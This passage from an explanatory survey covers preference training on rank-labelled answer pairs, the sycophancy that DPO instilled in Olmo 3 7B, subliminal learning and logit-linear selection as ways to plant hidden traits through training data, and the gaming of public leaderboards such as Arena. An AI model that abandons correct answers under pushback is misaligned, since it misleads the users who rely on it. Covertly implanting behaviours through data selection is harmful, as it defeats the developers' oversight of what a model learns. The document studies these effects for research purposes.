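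Sun and colleagues found that adding an SFT term protects basic skills. In early tests on search tasks, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83%. The share was 97% with ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT on the chosen answers. They also trained the student separately on pairs from four families and merged the changes. The merged student averaged 58.0 on the search benchmarks, compared with 52.8 after training on all the pairs together and 50.7 before any training. Merging also made the student's behavior less extreme. A student that combined the Search-R1 changes with those from a Qwen3 pair adapted its searches 57% of the time and verified information 61% of the time.

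### A ranking for every prompt

An overall ranking gives the wrong label whenever the lower-ranked model is better at the subject in question. Arena can't simply run a separate leaderboard for every subject. Questions about the database language SQL, for instance, make up 0.6% of its prompts, and a stable ranking for them alone would take about a million votes in total. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, instead trained a language model to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models:

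P(i beats j on prompt x) = σ(θ_i(x) − θ_j(x))

where θ_i(x) is model i's score for that prompt. It learned these scores from up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The ranking for a single prompt thus draws on votes about many similar ones.

To test the idea, Frick and colleagues built a router that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted score. It sent most maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and most creative writing prompts to an experimental Gemini. In January 2025 it reached first place on Arena with a score of 1,389, 25 points above the best single model. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons with that model, so knowing the prompt helps modestly.

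Frick and colleagues used these rankings for routing and evaluation, not to label training data. None of the training experiments described above used them either, so we don't know whether they would produce better students. They would correct some labels, for example by marking o1's answer as preferred for a proof and Gemini's for a poem. But the ranking depends only on the prompt, not on what either model wrote. Within maths, o1 would still win nearly every time, so features typical of its answers would predict the label just as well as before.

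Prompt-level rankings may be more useful for deciding which prompts to include. One version of the model also predicts how likely voters are to call a tie or rate both answers bad. A developer could drop prompts where neither answer is likely to win, such as easy factual questions, and use the predicted chance of winning as a soft label for the rest.

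## Olmo 3: a released model trained this way, and the sycophancy it acquired

Most of the student models described so far were built only for experiments. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, which had earlier made Tülu 3, used rank-labelled pairs to train a model for public release, Olmo 3 7B Instruct. It also released the training data and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check what each stage did. Blank and colleagues did so in August 2026 and found that the preference stage had more than doubled how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user objected.

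### The recipe

*Olmo 3* describes three training stages after pretraining: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relies partly on rules for checking answers. The DPO stage uses about 260,000 preference pairs from three sources.

About 125,000 of the preference pairs follow Geng and colleagues' delta learning recipe. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model has more than fifty times as many parameters as the smaller, compared with twice as many in Geng and colleagues' best model pair.

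For another 125,000 pairs, four models from a pool of more than twenty answered each prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations in which only the final answers differ. The developers again labelled the answers by which model wrote them, preferring GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 or using the same pair of Qwen models. Slightly more than half of the dataset is therefore rank-labelled.

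The developers made several attempts at the judged pairs. They first updated the method behind the Tülu 3 data by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and collecting answers from newer models. The resulting data worked no better than the preference data for their previous model, OLMo 2. They suspect that most of the new models were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. So they made sure that two of the four answers always came from weak or older models, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows how each version affected an early checkpoint of the 7B model.

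| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| New judged pairs, first version | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 |
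| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 |

The Qwen pairs, which needed no judge, did as well on average as the best judged pairs. They helped much more with maths but made the student worse at following precise instructions, which IFEval measures. The developers combined the two kinds of pairs because their strengths seemed to complement each other. The combination leads the Qwen pairs by 2.8 points, but the lead would be only 1.0 point without BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

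The Qwen pairs' success was not guaranteed, since Curci and colleagues had gained less than one point from the same two models with the much smaller OLMo 2 1B as the student.

In a fifth of the pairs in each half of the data, the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, by at least 564 tokens for the Qwen pairs and 538 for the judged pairs. To keep the student from learning to ramble, the developers filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The student then scored lower on maths tests, where longer answers help, but the developers nearly always preferred its shorter answers when they read them. After reinforcement learning, it also overtook the version trained without length control. The developers suspect that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during reinforcement learning.

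In the finished model, the DPO stage raised the MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.8 to 43.3. The average over the safety tests barely changed, but resistance to two sets of jailbreaks fell, from 90.0 to 82.9 and from 80.9 to 72.5, much as it had in Geng and colleagues' experiments. None of the benchmarks in *Olmo 3* measures sycophancy, so the developers would not have learned of it from these results.

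### Other released models

The institute also released Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its preference stage used only rank-labelled pairs, 150,000 for the 7B version and 200,000 for the 32B version. The same two Qwen models wrote the responses, this time with reasoning switched on. Labelling pairs with a judge would have required responses from a varied pool of models that show their reasoning, and few open ones existed.

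These pairs raised an early 7B student's average on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B, which wrote those answers, averaged 83.2. Geng and colleagues, however, had found that SFT helps when the answers come from a stronger model. The Olmo developers think their student had already seen better examples during its SFT stage.

*Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3, a small model that Hugging Face released in 2025, as a precedent for pairing models of different reasoning ability. It's hard to say how many other models from 2025 and 2026 were trained on such pairs, because few developers publish their preference data.

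### Pressing the model to change a correct answer

Blank and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. After the model answers a question correctly, the user objects. There are eleven objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," and none suggests another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so a switch is unlikely to mean that the model didn't know the answer. Only 1,032 questions in the whole set met that condition, so the ones used tend to be easy.

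| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| After the final reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| After DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the rise happened in the DPO stage, and the Qwen pairs contributed more to it than the judged pairs. (The study's main text gives 35% for the Qwen pairs, but its detailed results give 38.1%.) After DPO on all pairs, the rate at which the model changed its answer ranged from 0% to 92%, depending on the wording of the objection. The rate went up for ten of the eleven objections, so the rise doesn't depend on a single phrase.

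Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The model gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The weakness therefore existed before the preference stage, which made the model give in more often to users who say only that it is wrong.

Reversing the labels is the most convincing experiment because it keeps the prompts and answers the same. With Qwen3 0.6B as the chosen model, the student gave in 0.6% of the time, as rarely as Qwen3 0.6B itself. With the original labels, it gave in 38.1% of the time, so the difference must come from which model's answers were labeled as better. The reversal didn't produce a better student, which still gave in to 82% of the objections that named a wrong answer. Its accuracy on the full MMLU set also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often reached the length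 limit before answering.

### Predicting the student from its two teachers

To find out whether this holds for other models, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same prompts. They trained 15 more students, each on answers from two models in one family. They then tried to predict each student's rate from

ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the chosen and rejected models' own rates of giving in. This follows from the best-fitting reward for rank-labelled pairs, ln(p_C/p_R), with a rate on the test standing in for the probability of an answer. It accounted for 76% of the variation between students (R² = 0.76). Eight of the pairings show where the rule works and where it doesn't.

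| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate (12.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6% | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
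| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |

In the first row, the student gives in almost three times as often as the model it was supposed to learn from. Imitation can't explain this overshoot, but the mathematics of DPO predicts it. In the sixth row, training the student to prefer Llama 3.2 1B's answers made it firmer, even though Llama gives in about twice as often as the student did before training. Imitation can't explain this either. The student became firmer because the rejected model gives in even more often than Llama.

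In the two Qwen3 pairings of 14B and 4B, the 14B model gives in slightly less than the 4B model, so preferring its answers should have made the student a little firmer, but the student's rate of giving in nearly doubled. Preferring the larger Qwen model always made the student more sycophantic, whereas with OLMo 2, preferring the smaller, more sycophantic model had this effect. Neither size nor the measured rates explains every result, and their effects are hard to separate because larger models usually give in more.

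The good overall fit also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gives in, so any ratio involving it is extreme. If we recompute the fit from the published rates without the six students whose data included that model, R² for the remaining ten falls to about 0.2. There is strong evidence that a very large difference between the teachers carries over to the student, but much weaker evidence that a moderate one does.

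Blank and colleagues extended the rule to judged pairs by averaging the rates of the models that wrote the chosen answers, weighted by how many each wrote, and doing the same for the rejected answers. The judged half of the Olmo data fitted the same line. Larger models tend both to win a judge's approval and to give in more, which may be why judged pairs raised the rate at all. However, many models wrote the answers on each side, so no single model's extreme rate dominates the average.

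### Tülu 3 and other training methods

Tülu 3's own DPO stage, which used judged pairs, made the model slightly firmer, lowering the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept that stage's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. Training Tülu on the Olmo preference data gave a rate of 28.6%. The effect is therefore not limited to one student model or one set of prompts.

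The effect may be limited to one kind of objection. When the user named a wrong answer, the Tülu student trained on Qwen pairs gave in 59.7% of the time, down from 71.4% before DPO and about the same as the official model's 61.2%. Whether the Qwen pairs make a model more sycophantic in general therefore depends on how users tend to object.

Switching from DPO to a related method didn't help. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT version of Olmo 3 on the full preference data with six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers, including ORPO, SimPO and both versions of APO. The rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, compared with 31.6% for DPO. The highest rate, from APO's "down" version, isn't reliable because that model gave no readable answer in about half of the second turns. ORPO's rate of 44.1% doesn't have this problem.

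SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, slightly less than half of DPO's increase. The rest probably comes from the contrast with the rejected answers, but the comparison isn't exact because the SFT run used a larger learning rate.

### Why reading the pairs doesn't reveal the problem

Blank and colleagues searched the dataset for conversations in which Qwen3 32B gives in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn, and a keyword search followed by a check by an AI rater found just 11 of these in which a user corrected a fact. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one did it better.

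A reviewer would instead see two ordinary answers to, say, a maths problem, the first of them clearly better. Any sign of a deferential author could be too faint to notice. Suppose some small feature of style points to the chosen answer in 51% of pairs and to the rejected one in 49%. A reader could not detect that pattern from a single pair. Over 125,000 pairs, though, the feature would point to the chosen answer 63,750 times, which is 1,250 more than expected by chance, or about seven standard deviations. Training adds up a small update from each pair, so a student can learn a pattern that no reader would find. Nobody has yet identified such a feature in the Olmo data.

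Blank and colleagues also tried an automatic filter, probe-based data attribution, but it did no better. The method measures how DPO changed the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) on the test questions, then looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier research removing 30,000 had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

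They also trained students on random subsets of the Qwen pairs.

| Number of Qwen pairs | Student gives in |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% |

The student trained on 75,000 random pairs was about as sycophantic as the released model's DPO version, so using less data does little to reduce sycophancy unless the developer also gives up much of the training. Blank and colleagues interpret the gradual rise in sycophancy as a sign that many pairs across the dataset each contribute a little. The subsets can't prove this, because if a small group of pairs were responsible, a random tenth of the data would still contain about a tenth of that group. Neither a search for explicit examples nor a filter found such a group, which is stronger evidence for their interpretation.

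### Subliminal learning and logit-linear selection

Two lines of laboratory research have deliberately produced similar effects. The first is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it write lists of random numbers. Another model trained on those numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal, though owls appeared nowhere in the data.

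According to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect to be stronger when teacher and student had the same architecture. Later experiments often use one model as both teacher and student, as *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) does with Qwen 2.5 7B. The Olmo student and its Qwen teachers belong to different families, so Cloud and colleagues' experiments alone don't give us reason to expect a strong effect.

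Logit-linear selection comes closer. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes some behaviour. A teacher model gives each pair the score

[ln p(y_w | x, s) − ln p(y_w | x)] − [ln p(y_l | x, s) − ln p(y_l | x)]

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that the teacher writes answer y to prompt x when it has the system prompt, and p(y | x) is the probability without it. The score is high if the system prompt makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Training uses only the pairs with the highest scores. In one experiment, s told the teacher to respond in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, but a student that trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish.

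Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with an approximation:

ln p(y | x, s) ≈ ψ(x, y) · φ(s)

Here ψ(x, y) is a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers describing the prompt and answer, and φ(s) is a list of the same length describing the system prompt. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each training pair and each behaviour then has a direction, and almost every pair points very slightly towards or away from "answer in Spanish". If thousands of pairs point slightly towards it, their sum can produce the behaviour, as in the example with 51% and 49%.

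| | Subliminal learning | Logit-linear selection | Olmo 3's Qwen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the data | One model with a special instruction | Whoever wrote the existing dataset | Two models of very different size |
| Source of the trait | The instruction | The selection of pairs | The difference between the two models |
| Training | SFT, typically on numbers | DPO on ordinary prompts | DPO on ordinary prompts |
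| Student | Usually the same model as the teacher | Can come from another family | Comes from another family |
| Intended? | Yes | Yes | No |

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the selected pairs can affect students other than the model that scored them. It used the method to pick pairs meant to increase sycophancy from Tülu 2.5, an older preference dataset. Every student trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than when trained on randomly chosen ones.

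Blank and colleagues repeated this result with the Tülu 2.5 data, but the same method failed on Olmo's Qwen pairs. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made students at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, and made no difference with Olmo's training settings. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from the dataset didn't reduce sycophancy either. The researchers suggest that selecting pairs has little effect when nearly every pair already carries the signal.

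The system prompt that defined sycophancy may also have contributed to the failure. It was chosen from twelve descriptions of a compliant character because it raised the model's rate of giving in the most, from 22.6% to 38.6%. A prompt that told the model to be extremely sycophantic raised the rate by only 0.8 points. If such a direct description barely affects the behaviour, a method that selects pairs based on a description could easily miss pairs that affect it strongly.

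Lecture notes from MIT describe such effects as amplifying a model's existing tendencies instead of giving it new ones. That fits Olmo 3, which already gave in to nearly every user who named a wrong answer.

### Do the labels simply reward agreement?

There is a more familiar explanation for sycophancy. Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, and training then amplifies this preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let p be the probability that the student agrees with it before training. Let Δ be the average reward of answers that agree minus the average reward of answers that correct the user. If training moves the student only a little, the probability of agreeing changes by about

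p(1 − p) · Δ / β

with β as in the RLHF objective. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the inverse of this quantity.) The student becomes more sycophantic if Δ is positive and less so if it is negative. It hardly changes if it already agrees almost always or almost never.

Preference pairs can show whether labels favour agreement only when one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive, then Δ is also positive, provided that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly. Δ may not be positive even if raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for the correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

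To see how common a positive Δ is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a false belief, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, which were the majority.

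In the Olmo data, the labels mostly favour corrections. Blank and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rate how much each answer in a pair agreed with the user, without telling it which answer was chosen. About 5.9% of chosen answers agreed with the user, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases, compared with 87.3% when the belief was true. A student that learned directly from these examples should have become better at telling a justified objection from a mistaken one.

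This is good evidence against the familiar explanation for this dataset, but it doesn't refute Shapira and colleagues' formula. On the two-turn test, Qwen3 32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6%. The reward that best fits the labels, ln(p_C/p_R), would be ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1, for giving in and ln(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1, for holding firm. Δ is therefore strongly positive on this test, even though the training data contains almost no such conversations. In both accounts, training amplifies whichever behaviour gets the higher reward. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias to raters' opinions about agreement, while in Olmo 3 it seems to come from a difference between the two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3 extended to situations it had not seen in the pairs.

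The student might also have become more obedient in general, since "Correct yourself immediately" is an instruction as well as an objection. The benchmarks don't support this, because the Qwen pairs alone lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6. But they don't rule it out, because IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting rules, which is different from yielding to a user.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They haven't tested this method, and it would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training. It also doesn't fit directly into Olmo 3's preference stage, because DPO has no separate reward to correct.

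Blank and colleagues instead recommend choosing two models that give in about equally often, or having a judge select from many models. Choosing models with similar rates doesn't always prevent the student from giving in more often. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B gave in 26.3% and 24.2% of the time, yet the rate for the student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers still rose from 12.5% to 21.9%. A developer who uses rank-labelled pairs should therefore run the two-turn test on the trained student as well as on the models that wrote its data.

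## What happens when developers aim at the leaderboard

In most of the experiments so far, the order of the two models was hardly in doubt. Qwen3 32B is better than Qwen3 0.6B at nearly everything, and nobody benefits from claiming otherwise. But customers and investors read public leaderboards, so developers have good reason to try to raise their models' ranks. Anyone who uses such a ranking to label preference pairs inherits the resulting errors.

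### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an Arena score of 1,417 for it, enough for second place. In the same sentence, it attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta had released.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emojis. Arena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on April 12.

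In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

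The released model was better than 32nd place suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on an index that combines benchmark results. Scores on Arena were also close together, so a small difference in score could lower a model's rank by many places.

A developer who built rank-labelled pairs that week could easily have mislabelled them. The leaderboard put Maverick second, but the downloadable version belonged in 32nd place. If the developer had paired that version with any of the roughly thirty models in between, every label would have favoured the model that voters liked less. The only warning on the leaderboard was the word "Experimental" in the model's name.

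### Choosing the best of many private tests

Meta had tested many other versions. Singh and colleagues sampled Arena battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard under anonymous names, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Developers could see the private scores and publish only the model they preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few battles.

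Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Each measured score β̂ is the true score plus some chance error, and the winner is usually a model whose error was in its favour. For N variants with the same average score,

E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

where β̂_k is the score of any one variant chosen in advance.

The size of this effect on Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their revised paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the original simulation's result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary.

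The two sides seem to be describing different situations. Arena's figure is for identical models, whose scores differ only by luck. The highest of 50 random draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points is expected if each score has a standard error of about five points. Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 would be about 40 points above the average, and it would keep its lead in new votes.

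Singh and colleagues also tried both cases on Arena itself. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena rightly pointed out that this gap is within the margin of error, about 20 points for each copy. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their error ranges overlap only slightly, so some of the 38-point gap is probably real.

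Arena sees nothing wrong with a developer using private tests to find its best model. This is reasonable if the winning model gives voters better answers. But if the variants differ mainly in tone and formatting, the tests select for those, and Maverick's emojis suggest that this can happen.

### Training on Arena's own conversations

Private tests also give developers data, because every battle sends them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding it to the 29.7% gives 38.5%.

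Past prompts are useful because some of them come up again. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with SFT, varying only how much of the data came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard.

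| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that training on Arena data improves a model's answers to Arena's prompts but helps little with anything else. Arena replied that a gain on Arena-Hard isn't a gain on Arena, because Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and Goodhart's law suggests it may not hold for a model trained on prompts very similar to Arena-Hard's.

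MMLU isn't an ideal comparison either, because there is little reason to expect practice at conversation to help much with multiple-choice questions. The experiment also didn't test whether a student that does well on Arena-Hard is better at talking to users elsewhere. The results still show that a developer with access to these conversations can make a model look much stronger on such prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

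### What Arena changed

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. In September 2025 it began marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough votes after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

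The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in October 2026, would also have covered the Maverick problem. A developer who wants a public score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena did not adopt the two proposals that would have limited private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three. Developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive the results privately and withdraw the models they don't want. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

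### Why unrelated competitors can change the order

A leaderboard can also go wrong when everyone submits the right model. Fleisig and colleagues trace this to the Borda count, an election method. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. When voters have different tastes, a Bradley–Terry fit tends to order models as a Borda count would. A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a third candidate can change the order of the first two.

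Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A, so B leads. Then model C joins. The 55 voters who prefer B rank the models B, A, C, while the other 45 rank them A, C, B. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A gets 45 × 2 + 55 × 1 = 145 points, B gets 55 × 2 = 110, and C gets 45. A now leads, although 55 voters still prefer B to A. Labelling A's answers as chosen over B's would go against that majority, even though every vote was honest.

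This reversal couldn't happen if one set of Bradley–Terry scores described all voters and all prompts. But on Arena, a model's win rate can depend heavily on the language or subject. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data and recalculated the ranking, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Having fewer votes explains only part of this movement.

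They then tested how far somebody could exploit the weakness, using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models.

| Type of manipulation | What is dishonest about it | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes don't reflect which answer was better | 20 places |
| Strategic prompting | Votes are honest, but the prompts favour one model | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Extra copies of other models enter the contest | 15 places |
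| Nomination and prompting combined | Both of the above | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places was exceptional, and only nine models gained more than ten places from the combination. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move by voting or nomination, so a rise of many places may reflect a gain of only a few points. The researchers also allowed themselves a generous limit of 10,000 votes or prompts, about a tenth of the dataset. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, a tenth would be about 920,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for search or code, are more vulnerable. The researchers did not test these methods on a live site.

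Dishonest voting and slanted prompts need different defences. Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering dishonest voting with verified accounts and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual patterns since September 2025. A leaderboard could counter slanted prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in one language would count for less.

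To counter extra copies, they propose a version of the Borda count that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. This gives models near the bottom much less influence on the order at the top. In their test, it reduced the largest rise from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Extra chances, special training and narrow leads

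Submitting copies of a model can benefit a developer even when all voters share the same tastes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that every submission is public. Each copy still gets its own random sample of votes, which gives the developer another chance at a high score. This helps because the leading models are so close. When the paper was written, the first-placed model on Arena won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth.

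Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models concerned receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer submits two identical copies and declares the first one better. If the first scores 1,480 and the second 1,500, both get 1,480. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,480, both keep their scores. Either way, the first copy gets the score it would have had alone, and the second can never finish above it. Hays and colleagues prove that under this rule a developer can gain very little from copies, and less as the number of votes grows. If developers rank their models honestly, the leaderboard also becomes more accurate.

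Developers can also train a model specifically for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 paper by Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, studies this. According to Hays and colleagues, the paper treats the situation as a game in which a benchmark's designer moves first and developers respond, possibly with improvements that help only on that benchmark. Fleisig and colleagues report that it also analyses a countermeasure called tune-before-test, which gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before measuring it, so that earlier training of this kind is less of an advantage. This would be hard to apply on Arena, where many of the leading models belong to companies that don't let outsiders train them freely.

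In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three of these, or deleting five, was enough to change which model came first. Changing randomly chosen votes had almost no effect on the ranking.

Three votes can only decide the order of two models that are practically tied, and training labels based on such an order would be close to random anyway. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margin of error, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A developer who ignores differences within the margin of error therefore avoids the most fragile part of the ranking.

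### How much of a rank is style

The Maverick episode involved no false votes. People apparently preferred its long, cheerful answers, which raises the question of how much of any model's score comes from presentation. Arena's method for estimating this is called style control and dates from August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

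P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

β_A and β_B are the models' scores. The list z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, and γ contains a weight for each. For length, the entry before any further scaling is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so an answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 counts as 0.33. The computer estimates the scores and the weights together from the same votes. Each model's score is then an estimate of how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

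Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Anyone who built preference pairs from the uncorrected rankings might have trained a student model to prefer a small model's longer answers to a stronger model's shorter ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. It relies on votes that people happened to cast, not on an experiment that varied length alone. Some answers are longer because they explain more, so controlling for length may remove part of their real advantage. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style seemed to have a different effect there.

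Style control also misses any feature that isn't on its list. It moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 32nd. The difference in tone probably explains part of that gap, though the two versions may also have differed in substance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended form of style control that also counts emojis and rates how positive or negative each answer sounds.

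### A wrong order, and a right order won by style

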